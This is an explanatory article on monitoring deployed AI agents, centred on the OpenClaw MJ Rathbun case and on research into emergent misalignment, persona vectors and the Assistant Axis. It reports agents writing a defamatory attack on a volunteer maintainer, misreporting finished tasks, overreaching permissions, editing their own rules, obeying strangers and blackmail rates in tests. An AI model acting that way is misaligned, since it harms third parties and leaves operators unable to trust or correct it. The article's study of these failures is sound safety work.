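# AI agents that go rogue after release: monitoring their behaviour and personality

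## What a released agent is made of, and who can still reach it

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with tools and reads the result. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can send an email, run a command or buy a ticket, then continue based on the result. Releasing an agent means putting it to work outside a test, on real systems or the open internet. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. An agent goes rogue when it acts against what the operator or the affected people have allowed, whether the cause is a badly worded instruction, a stranger's trick or something else.

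In a laboratory, one team usually owns the machine, reads the logs and can switch everything off. After release, control is divided. The operator may be asleep while the agent works, the people who wrote the software may have no connection to the machine it runs on, and someone who gets an unpleasant email from an agent may have no way to find out whose it is. The agent's memory, instructions and even the file that describes its personality can also be different a month later. Researchers and developers disagree about whether to monitor the agent's personality, monitor its actions, restrict release or hold operators to account. How well any of these can work depends on what an agent is made of and who can reach each part.

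### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, an open-source program created by Peter Steinberger, is a convenient example because so many people run it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal AI agent of early 2026 and reports more than 220,000 installations. OpenAI hired Steinberger that February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the program would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). An operator installs OpenClaw on a computer or a rented server and links it to chat apps, email and files.

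The language model selects the agent's actions. It takes in text and returns text, and it retains nothing between sessions, so anything the agent appears to remember has to reach the model again as text.

The model runs in a loop. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) took apart an OpenClaw installation to see what evidence it leaves behind, and they describe how this loop works. Suppose the operator writes over Telegram that a dentist's appointment needs moving. An always-running process called the gateway collects the persona file, the operating rules, some memory and the conversation so far, and sends them to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to check the calendar. If it requests a tool, the gateway runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model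 returns a final message.

Tools are the actions the gateway can run, such as reading and writing files, executing shell commands and driving a web browser. Skills are folders of written guidance on how to use the tools for a particular task. They can also hold scripts, which Wang and colleagues point out run directly on the machine without the model inspecting them. Credentials are the passwords and keys that let the tools act in the operator's name. OpenClaw stores them outside the agent's working folder, the workspace, but according to its *Agent workspace* page, tools can reach files elsewhere on the computer unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which confines them.

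The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files, with one log per day and a file named MEMORY.md for what should last.

Scheduled tasks let the agent act when nobody has written to it. A standard setup includes one that checks every 30 minutes for anything that needs attention. Such tasks replaced an older checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, as described on OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page. While a task runs, the agent can rewrite the notes attached to it. Operators can also grant "standing orders", which give the agent permanent authority over a defined piece of work. In early 2026, at least, agents acted on their own less than this design suggests. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail on isolated servers. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, and the agents mostly asked for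 detailed instructions even when told to work independently. Bugs caused some of this, and OpenClaw has gone through many versions since.

The remaining part is the persona file, SOUL.md. A persona is the stable character an agent shows, such as its tone, values and response to pressure. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling the file with tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and a default level of bluntness, and advises against using it for security policy. OpenClaw's developers want operating rules kept in a separate file, AGENTS.md, apart from voice and style.

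### What can change after release

Wang and colleagues sort everything that lasts between sessions into capability, identity and knowledge, and match each to files on the operator's disk.

| Lasting state | What it determines | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent can do | The skills folder, with its instructions and scripts |
| Identity | Who the agent is and how it should behave | SOUL.md (persona), IDENTITY.md (name and style), USER.md (profile of the owner), AGENTS.md (operating rules) |
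| Knowledge | What the agent has learned | MEMORY.md, along with the daily logs |

Both the operator and the agent can edit all of these files, by design. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the text a new agent starts with, ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and the only check on a rewrite is the request "If you change this file, tell the user". The default rules in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* go further. An agent that learns a lesson is supposed to write it into the relevant skill or into AGENTS.md itself, the file that contains its rules. The developers' reasoning is easy to see, since an assistant that never adapted to its owner would be a poor one. But the agent can therefore alter the description of how it should behave, and the new version shapes every later session.

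An OpenClaw agent controls only part of its own setup. According to an appendix in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on building agents as objects in the programming language Python, the model can write the contents of the start-up files, but the program and its developers control which files go into the model's instructions and how much of each. By default, OpenClaw passes on at most 20,000 characters of a start-up file and cuts the rest, so a rule that an operator writes in a long file may never reach the model. The settings file has stronger protection, because since version 2026.4.23, according to an advisory in the vulnerability database OSV, the program rejects an agent's changes to its own settings except for a short list that covers prompts, the choice of model and when to respond to a mention in a group chat.

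That list includes the choice of model, which is a bigger exception than it looks because after a change of model, the same persona file, memory and credentials belong to a system with different training. The operator can switch models, and the agent can do so for a single session.

Outsiders have no direct access to the files, but they can message the agent, and the agent writes to the files. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them.

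### Three ways to release an agent

A model's developer can also host the agent. OpenAI, for example, runs ChatGPT Agent on a virtual computer that it hosts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, notes that OpenAI therefore controls both the model and the program around it, and can see the setting in which the agent works.

Alternatively, the operator hosts the agent and rents the model, usually by running OpenClaw with Claude or Gemini. The agent's files, credentials and schedule are on the operator's machine, but at every turn of the loop the program sends text to the company that serves the model (the provider). The provider can log or refuse those calls.

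An operator can also do without a provider, but only by running an open-weight model on hardware the operator controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without its developer, and Ollama is a program for running such models locally. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes using the two together and notes that an operator can change the engine that runs the model without altering the agent program. Shapira and colleagues used the same agent program to run some agents on Claude Opus and others on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Many companies rent out access to open-weight models, and an operator who uses one of these companies still has a provider.

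Many business products fall between hosting and self-hosting. For example, customers configure HubSpot's Breeze agents, which run on HubSpot's platform with OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither the platform nor the customer fully sees or controls what the other contributed.

### Who can see the agent, and who can stop it

| | Agent hosted by the model's developer | Self-hosted agent, provider's model | Self-hosted agent, open-weight model on the operator's hardware |
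|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent program | Sees the task, the model's text and the actions. Can halt the agent or change the program. | Has no automatic view of the operator's files. Can publish a corrected version, which helps only where operators install it. | Same as with a provider's model. |
| Model provider | Is the same company. | Sees the text going to the model and coming back. Can refuse calls or close the account. | None. The company that trained the model sees nothing and cannot recall copies. |
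| Operator | Sees what the product displays. Can use whatever stop control the product has. | Sees transcripts, files, logs and as much reasoning as the provider returns. Can stop the program, delete jobs, revoke credentials and edit files. | Sees the same records and can also inspect the model at work. Can stop it by the same means. |
| Website or platform | Sees requests and an account, sometimes with proof of which company's agent sent them. Can block or suspend. | Sees requests and an account, often with no sign of an agent. Can block or suspend on its own service. | Same as with a provider's model. |
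| Affected stranger | Sees the email, post or payment. Can complain to the company if the agent's origin is clear. | Sees the email, post or payment. Can block the sender or complain to the platform. | Same as with a provider's model. |

Several parties can stop an agent everywhere at once if the model's developer hosts the model, but only the operator can if the agent runs on local hardware with an open-weight model. In every setup, the stranger who is harmed first has the least power to stop the agent. This is the basic reason control weakens after release, and it applies even when the agent is neither clever nor hostile.

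If a provider refuses to serve an agent, the agent loses the model that chooses its actions, but its files, credentials and schedule remain on the operator's machine and will work with another model. A scheduled job may not need a model at all. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* page includes an example that only runs a shell script every 15 minutes. A provider also sees only what passes through the model. If a skill contains a script, the provider may see the command that starts it and the output it returns, but not what the script does while it runs.

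In principle, the operator of a self-hosted agent can see more of what it does than anyone else. Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw and found full transcripts on disk, including each tool call with its arguments and result, along with records of scheduled runs and older copies of the settings. But providers decide how much of a model's reasoning to send back, and for current Claude and Gemini models they send summaries. OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text given to the model at each point, and if someone edits the persona file by hand, the transcript won't show it. The version Gruber and Hilgert studied deleted its running logs after 24 hours, and current versions keep the history of scheduled runs for seven days, so an operator who looks into a complaint two weeks later will find some of the record gone.

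All of this assumes that the operator opens the files. Most operators probably read the chat window instead. For some models, OpenClaw sends only the final text there and leaves out the tool calls, so the operator reads the agent's own report of its work. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report. Operators may also leave, and OpenClaw's upgrade instructions include a step for finding jobs whose human owner has left. Somebody has to delete the owner's profile for that deletion to stop the job's next run.

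Websites and strangers have much less information about an agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, seven publish the stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to verify them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. For 21 of the 30, the survey found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Even hosted agents may lack a stop button. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, and some business platforms can only stop all agents at once. These figures are based on public documentation up to the end of 2025, so a product may have features that its documentation omits. They also exclude OpenClaw, and the operator of a self-hosted agent decides whether to identify it at all.

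Outsiders lack attribution, a way to trace an observed agent to the account or operator responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution to a car's licence plate, which links the car to a driver through a registry without displaying the driver's name. Many online services identify users only by pseudonym, so a platform that suspends an agent's account may still not know who ran it. Chan and colleagues argue that systems outside the agent would have to provide this link and channels for reporting incidents.

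### Four causes of rogue behaviour

Two agents can do the same damage for quite different reasons.

The goal or the permission may be too broad. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent named Ash, which had full access to the machine, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it offered to reset the whole email setup. The researcher agreed, and Ash disabled its email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. Nobody had tampered with anything, but Ash's response was out of proportion to the request.

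Drift is slower. Persona drift is a measurable move away from the persona an agent was given, and behavioural drift is a measurable change in its actions compared with a reference period. For example, suppose an agent's owner keeps grumbling about needless questions. The agent notes in its memory that the owner dislikes interruptions, later adds to its rules that routine emails need no approval, and some weeks after that treats a complaint to a supplier as routine. Each step looks reasonable alone, so none would obviously have set off an alarm.

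An agent can also take instructions from people other than its owner. Messages, web pages and files all reach the model as text, so it can treat a stranger's sentence as an order. Another researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, got it to list its recent emails, with senders and subjects, by pleading that time was running out. OpenClaw's developers consider this kind of failure ordinary and summarise most incidents as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

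When people hear "rogue AI", they usually think of knowing overreach, in which an agent carries out an action even though the model's own text shows that the operator has forbidden it. For example, a hypothetical agent writes in its reasoning that it must ask before posting in public and that its owner is offline until morning, then posts without asking. "Knowing" here describes only what the record contains, not whether the software is aware of anything.

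Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action by whether the user directly instructed it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, or the agent initiated it alone, with a further category for actions nobody can place. That last category is necessary because the recorded reasoning is incomplete, and rerunning the agent does little to settle the question, since identical inputs can lead to different actions. The dispute over an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which the next section covers in full, has to be judged on records of this kind.

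The cause determines which remedy could work. Narrower permissions would have saved Ash's email however the model interpreted the request. They do less about drift within the permitted range, which somebody has to detect by comparing the agent's behaviour this month with an earlier month's. Adding another written rule looks like the weakest option against an agent that overrides a rule it has just restated.

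### Monitors and guardrails

A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's actions, text or internal activity and raises alarms. Internal activity means the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, and only whoever runs the model can read them. If an operator hosts an agent on their own machine but rents the model from a provider, the provider could inspect the model's internal activity but not the operator's disk, which the operator could inspect.

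A guardrail is a rule or mechanism that blocks, limits or corrects an agent's behaviour. Some guardrails are much stronger than others. OpenClaw's program code rejects an agent's attempts to change protected settings, whatever the model has written. The default AGENTS.md, by contrast, contains a written instruction to ask before sending emails, publishing posts or doing anything else that leaves the machine, which works only as long as the model follows it.

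An operator can set OpenClaw to require approval for each shell command, which is a firmer control than a written instruction to ask first. This requirement is off by default on a standard single-operator installation. The developers say they chose this default for convenience, and they also advise operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance. An operator who keeps the default relies on the written instruction, which is in a file that the agent is told to update.

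## The MJ Rathbun agent: one case in full

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published an article attacking his character. The main source is Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and its three sequels, in which he gathered evidence about the agent and eventually published its operator's account. Shambaugh never had access to the machine the agent ran on.

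### The rejected code and the attack

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers review changes to its code. Coding agents had been flooding them with poor submissions, so the project required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each new contribution. Shambaugh had found a way to speed up an operation on arrays of numbers, measured the gain and written it up as an exercise for beginners. This took longer than making the change himself, he explained in his second post, but he wanted to give newcomers a way into the project.

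MJ Rathbun took up the exercise on Tuesday 10 February. In *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on its own blog, the agent wrote that it had first replaced all 52 uses of a function across 20 files, then cut the change back to nine replacements in four files after the automatic tests failed. The post reads like a diligent beginner's notes. It lists lessons about array shapes and testing before submitting, and the first next step it lists is to wait for a review.

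Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was meant for human contributors. The agent then searched his record on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, and looked elsewhere online for personal information about him. It wrote a 1,100-word article, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI and presented invented details as fact. The agent published the article on its website, then linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

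The agent's main charge against Shambaugh was hypocrisy. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log it published on 11 February, it complained that Shambaugh's own 25% speedup had gone into matplotlib while its 36% speedup had not. But the 36% figure came from Shambaugh. In its original request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the agent credited the number to the benchmarks in the issue, which Shambaugh had run. The maintainers later decided that the gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

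For his third post, Shambaugh reconstructed the timing from GitHub's activity data. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour run. Later in the run, the agent apologised in the discussion thread and in a blog post, and kept submitting code to other projects. The attack stayed online after the apology, and it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

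### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh quotes their explanation at length in his fourth post. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes.

The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach but did not protect the people the agent might write about. The operator also switched between several models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator had the agent set up scheduled tasks to check for mentions, find projects, submit code and respond to comments, and the agent managed those tasks itself. It also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its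 work instead of receiving messages.

The operator said their supervision consisted of "five to ten word replies", typically "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". This is probably the most important detail in the account, because it means the agent had been bringing such comments to a human, who told it to stop.

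The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest the operator probably left out a "not". The operator says that after the agent reported the negative reactions, they told it only "you should act more professional". *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, published by The Decoder, quotes their apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh thought the apology was half-hearted.

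The agent gave a slightly different account in a GitHub comment, writing that its instructions after the incident were to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". It also appeared to claim that it had deployed itself, so Shambaugh had little trust in the comment.

### The persona file

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md, and Shambaugh reproduced it in full. It is clearly a reworking of OpenClaw's default. The table compares it with a copy of the default *SOUL.md* (2026) that another operator stored in March, which is close to the text that MJ Rathbun's file echoes.

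| | OpenClaw's default, March 2026 copy | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| Conflict | The agent may disagree | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)." | Nothing |
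| Limits | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |
| Rewriting the file | "This file is yours to evolve." | The same invitation, plus a request to tell the user about changes |

Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, an elaborate text that gets around its safety training, but the file contains no jailbreak and no instruction to harm anyone. Still, he finds it easy to see how an agent told to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech came to write a rant about someone who had rejected its code.

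MJ Rathbun's file omits both of the default's cautions about acting in public, and these omissions may matter as much as the additions. OpenClaw has since reworded the default but kept a line about checking before taking unrequested public actions. Its advice on sharpening a persona also includes a warning that the tone of public replies should still suit the setting. The agent's separate operating rules may have contained the default instruction to ask before publishing. If so, "you respond, dont ask me" overrode it, at least for replies.

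The operator could not say when two lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added to the file or changed. They are among the lines most relevant to a quarrel with a maintainer. The agent could have written them, since the file included an invitation to revise it, and the agent could have picked up ideas during its early time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But "amendment" is misspelled in the free-speech line, and Shambaugh counts that line among those that sound human, so it looks like the operator typed it.

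### Three explanations

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or expected it and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

The main reasons to suspect a human impostor are that nothing like this had happened before and that people do pretend to be bots. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, also pointed to fakery on Moltbook and called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent. But the account stayed active around the clock for 59 hours, and it researched Shambaugh and produced two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have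 by hand. The posts are full of the stylistic habits of AI text, while the operator's own writing rambles and contains spelling mistakes. The operator's post also uses curly apostrophes, and the agent's posts use straight ones.

Hardly any of that evidence counts against the possibility that the operator ordered the attack. Scheduled tasks keep an account active all night whether or not someone also sends the agent instructions, and a model writes in the same style when a human has requested the text. Willison wrote on 12 February that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it. The operator is anonymous, could have invented their whole version of events, and might have wanted attention or enjoyed trolling. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral,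 although Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent.

The operator's denial, the agent's comment that guidance came only afterwards, the apology and the lack of further attacks all suggest that the agent acted autonomously rather than on an order. A troll would probably have attacked again, and there was little reason to expect the story to spread. But an operator who wanted to look innocent could have arranged most of this. Shambaugh's 75% seems a fair guess, though it rests on much weaker evidence than his 5%.

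Shambaugh divides the autonomous explanation in two. The operator may have written a combative file and ignored what followed, or the agent may have gradually made the file combative through its own edits. He gives no separate odds and suspects a mixture, in which the operator supplied several lines, the agent added and changed others, and nobody watched closely. The misspellings point to the operator, who also has a reason to play down their part. He notes in favour of self-editing that the default file encourages it and that many lines sound like AI. The second point is weak evidence, because an operator can paste in text that a chatbot wrote.

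Shambaugh argues that the scenario hardly matters, since personalised harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is right from the victim's point of view, but the scenario matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the next case. If the operator wrote the file, a reader could have spotted the problem on the first day. If the agent gradually rewrote it, the first version might have looked harmless, and only comparing later versions would have helped. If the operator ordered the attack, the file could have contained nothing hostile.

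### What the missing logs would settle

The operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", as quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). The transcripts that OpenClaw normally keeps would have shown whether the operator sent any message in the eight hours before the attack, which model wrote the article, and whether the agent had used its tools to edit SOUL.md. They might not have shown who wrote every line of that file, since they omit edits made by hand.

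No outsider can confirm that the published file was the one in use that night. A farewell post on the agent's blog contains the same text, minus the last several lines, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the two copies are not independent.

Model providers may still have some of the evidence. A provider that kept its records from 11 February would have the persona file as the model received it, but would need to know which customer's account to check. Because the operator rotated between providers, each would have records of only part of the agent's activity.

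### Where an alarm could have sounded

The persona file was the first warning, and it was available before the run began. The operator could read it at any time, and the providers received it with the agent's calls. Comparing it with the default file would have quickly shown that cautions were missing. If the agent had added lines itself, it was supposed to tell the operator, who either never got the message or didn't remember it.

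The agent's website contained another possible sign. In the undated *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent wrote that it was exploring ways to earn cryptocurrency to pay for access to models, which goes well beyond finding and fixing bugs. Anyone could see the page, but only the operator knew what the agent's task was supposed to be.

The first unusual actions came after the rejection. The agent's log lists commands that retrieved Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, under the comment "Research the target". Developers routinely look up one another's work, so GitHub had no obvious reason to react. The commands looked suspicious only when seen alongside the rejection and the draft that followed. The operator could have seen all of this on their own machine, and so could a provider if the agent used the same one throughout.

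The model's provider was the only outside party that could have stopped the article while the model was writing it. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such things when someone asks through their websites, but this agent's model wrote the article. The agent switched between several providers, so a refusal from one might only have delayed it.

The last chance to prevent the harm came when the agent published the article. The agent uploaded it to its public site with a few ordinary commands, and according to the operator, no human looked at it first. The operator followed the agent's work by reading its blog, and so would only find out about a bad post once it was public.

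The agent's link in the thread then alerted the maintainers. They could reject its code, but they could not reach the machine it ran on or identify its owner, so Shambaugh had to publicly ask whoever had deployed the agent to check on it. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, a maintainer of another project, the chemistry package PySCF, suggested blocking the account.

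The operator had asked for the blog in order to keep up with what the agent was doing, and by this time the change in tone was obvious to anyone who read it. The agent's lessons on 10 February were about arrays, but by 11 February they included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Its next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and documenting future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

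Finally, a complaint did reach the operator, the only person known to be able to switch the agent off. The agent itself reported the negative feedback, and the operator replied with five words about acting more professionally. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and gave Shambaugh no reason.

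## The case for watching the agent's personality

No rule in MJ Rathbun's persona file forbade searching a volunteer's past contributions for material to use against them. The operator could have added one afterwards, but the next quarrel would probably have taken some other form. A list of rules covers only the bad acts its writer imagined. People who think character matters most start from this problem, since a decent character should also guide an agent in situations nobody foresaw.

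The same file also appealed to the agent's character with the line "Don't be an asshole", but the agent attacked Shambaugh anyway. Supporters of this view therefore want developers to train good character into the model itself, rather than rely on such instructions, and want someone to keep checking that it is still there.

### Training a character into a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to have a particular character. According to its *Alignment* page, its alignment team tries to keep models helpful, honest and harmless, and "to develop and implement the ideal persona" for Claude. The company published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and an account of Claude's character in 2024. Academic researchers also train characters. *Open Character Training*, a 2025 paper on shaping the personas of AI assistants, covers kindly personas such as "loving" and one that the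 researchers deliberately made misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with what people want from it. So the technique can produce a bad character as well as a good one, depending on who does the training.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that character training shapes personality through data. Developers collect demonstrations of how the model should and should not behave, then train on them. The training changes the model's parameters, so an agent can't undo it by editing SOUL.md, and its effects are present whichever operator sets up the agent. Character training is a weaker guardrail than code that rejects an action, because it only makes bad behaviour less likely, but it can apply to acts that no programmer thought to block.

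There is some evidence that teaching an AI principles changes its conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic paper summarised in the monkfrom.earth blog post *Anthropic Built a Way to Read Claude's Mind in Plain English*, researchers taught Claude the reasoning behind good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Training on constitutional documents cut Claude's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is a large improvement but still too high a rate for release.

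### How a narrow fault can spoil a whole character

Stronger evidence that models have something like a character comes from experiments that damaged it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. They trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

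*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code in an educational context. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a model trained on the educational version still writes insecure code about as often as one trained on the original version, so both models learned the same bad habit but only one became broadly malicious. A plausible explanation is that code with hidden flaws suggests a malicious author, whereas flawed code for a lesson suggests a teacher. The educational framing doesn't fully protect the model. When the researchers added the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to its instructions, some of the misalignment came back, which a test without that sentence would have missed.

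OpenAI's researchers then showed that the flawed training data didn't have to be code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated good and bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. Only the bad advice produced broad misalignment, and it did so in every subject. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

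To find out why, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and tested which ones changed the model's behaviour. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

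Their explanation is that a model learns many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards whatever makes bad advice more likely, including playing a villain, so the model picks up the rest of the villain's behaviour too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

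The most useful result for monitoring is that a model's internal activity gave an earlier warning of misalignment than its answers did. The OpenAI team trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the ordinary misalignment test still read 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The team already knew what kind of fault to look for, though, and compared a model before and after one short round of training. An unknown fault in a model that has changed in many ways would be harder to find.

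Good behaviour also spread. Just over a hundred examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment from the model that had learned insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%. This directly supports the claim that character carries over, since the health examples contained no lessons about code or crime. But the carry-over was limited, as the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

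All of this happens during training, and an OpenClaw agent that edits its own notes does not retrain its model. Emergent misalignment could reach a released agent through a model update, an operator who fine-tunes an open-weight model on poor data, or a switch to a model that someone else has damaged. Drift that comes from memory or conversation has to be measured while the agent is working.

### Persona vectors

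*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to read personality traits from the numbers inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for the pattern in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

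Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure. It begins with five pairs of instructions, where one instruction in each pair brings the trait out and the other suppresses it. The model answers 20 questions under every instruction, which gives 200 answers, half with the trait and half without. For each answer, the researchers average the activations at a chosen layer over all the tokens. Call the resulting list of numbers h. The persona vector v is the difference between the two group averages:

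v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it)

Both groups answer the same questions, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels out what they share, such as the topic. *SYNC* (2026), a paper on combining several personas, explains that the persona direction is what remains.

To take a reading from a new answer, the monitor measures how far its activations lie along that direction. This measurement is called a projection:

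reading = (h · v) / |v|

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose a toy model has only two activations. Answers with the trait average (4, 5) and answers without it average (1, 1), so v is (3, 4), with length 5. A new answer with activations (2, 3) gives a reading of (2×3 + 3×4) / 5, or 3.6.

| | Activations | Reading |
|---|---|---|
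| Average without the trait | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| New answer | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| Average with the trait | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| New answer after steering, α = −0.4 | (0.8, 1.4) | 1.6 |

The new answer is a little under halfway from neutral to fully sycophantic. The last row is a correction, known as steering, in which the program adds a multiple of the vector while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait, while a negative one weakens it. Here, subtracting 0.4v brings the answer almost back to neutral without retraining the model. Developers can also use the same readings to check whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character and to flag training data likely to change it.

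Izawa and colleagues steered two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that strong steering made the text incoherent. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed even when this happened, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the damage. Weakening a trait did less damage than amplifying it, which is good for safety uses, but too much weakening also harmed the text. Steering only three attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens, reduced the damage considerably.

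Steering only when necessary also limits the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a fixed threshold on the projection is enough to decide, for each token, whether to intervene.

### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

A persona vector measures one trait, so someone has to choose the trait beforehand. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general measure of whether a model is still acting as the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

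Researchers had each of three models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions per role. A second model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like consultant and reviewer, with the default assistant close to the consultant and reviewer end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles the model fully played. This is the same subtraction that produces a persona vector, with "being the usual assistant" as the trait.

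The team then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed in their normal range during coding and writing tasks. They moved away from it, without any jailbreak, when the user sought therapy-like emotional support or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

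The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well, but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. This complicates the idea that an agent's personality changes gradually. An agent might seem normal during routine work and leave its usual range as soon as someone insults it, so an occasional check could easily miss the change.

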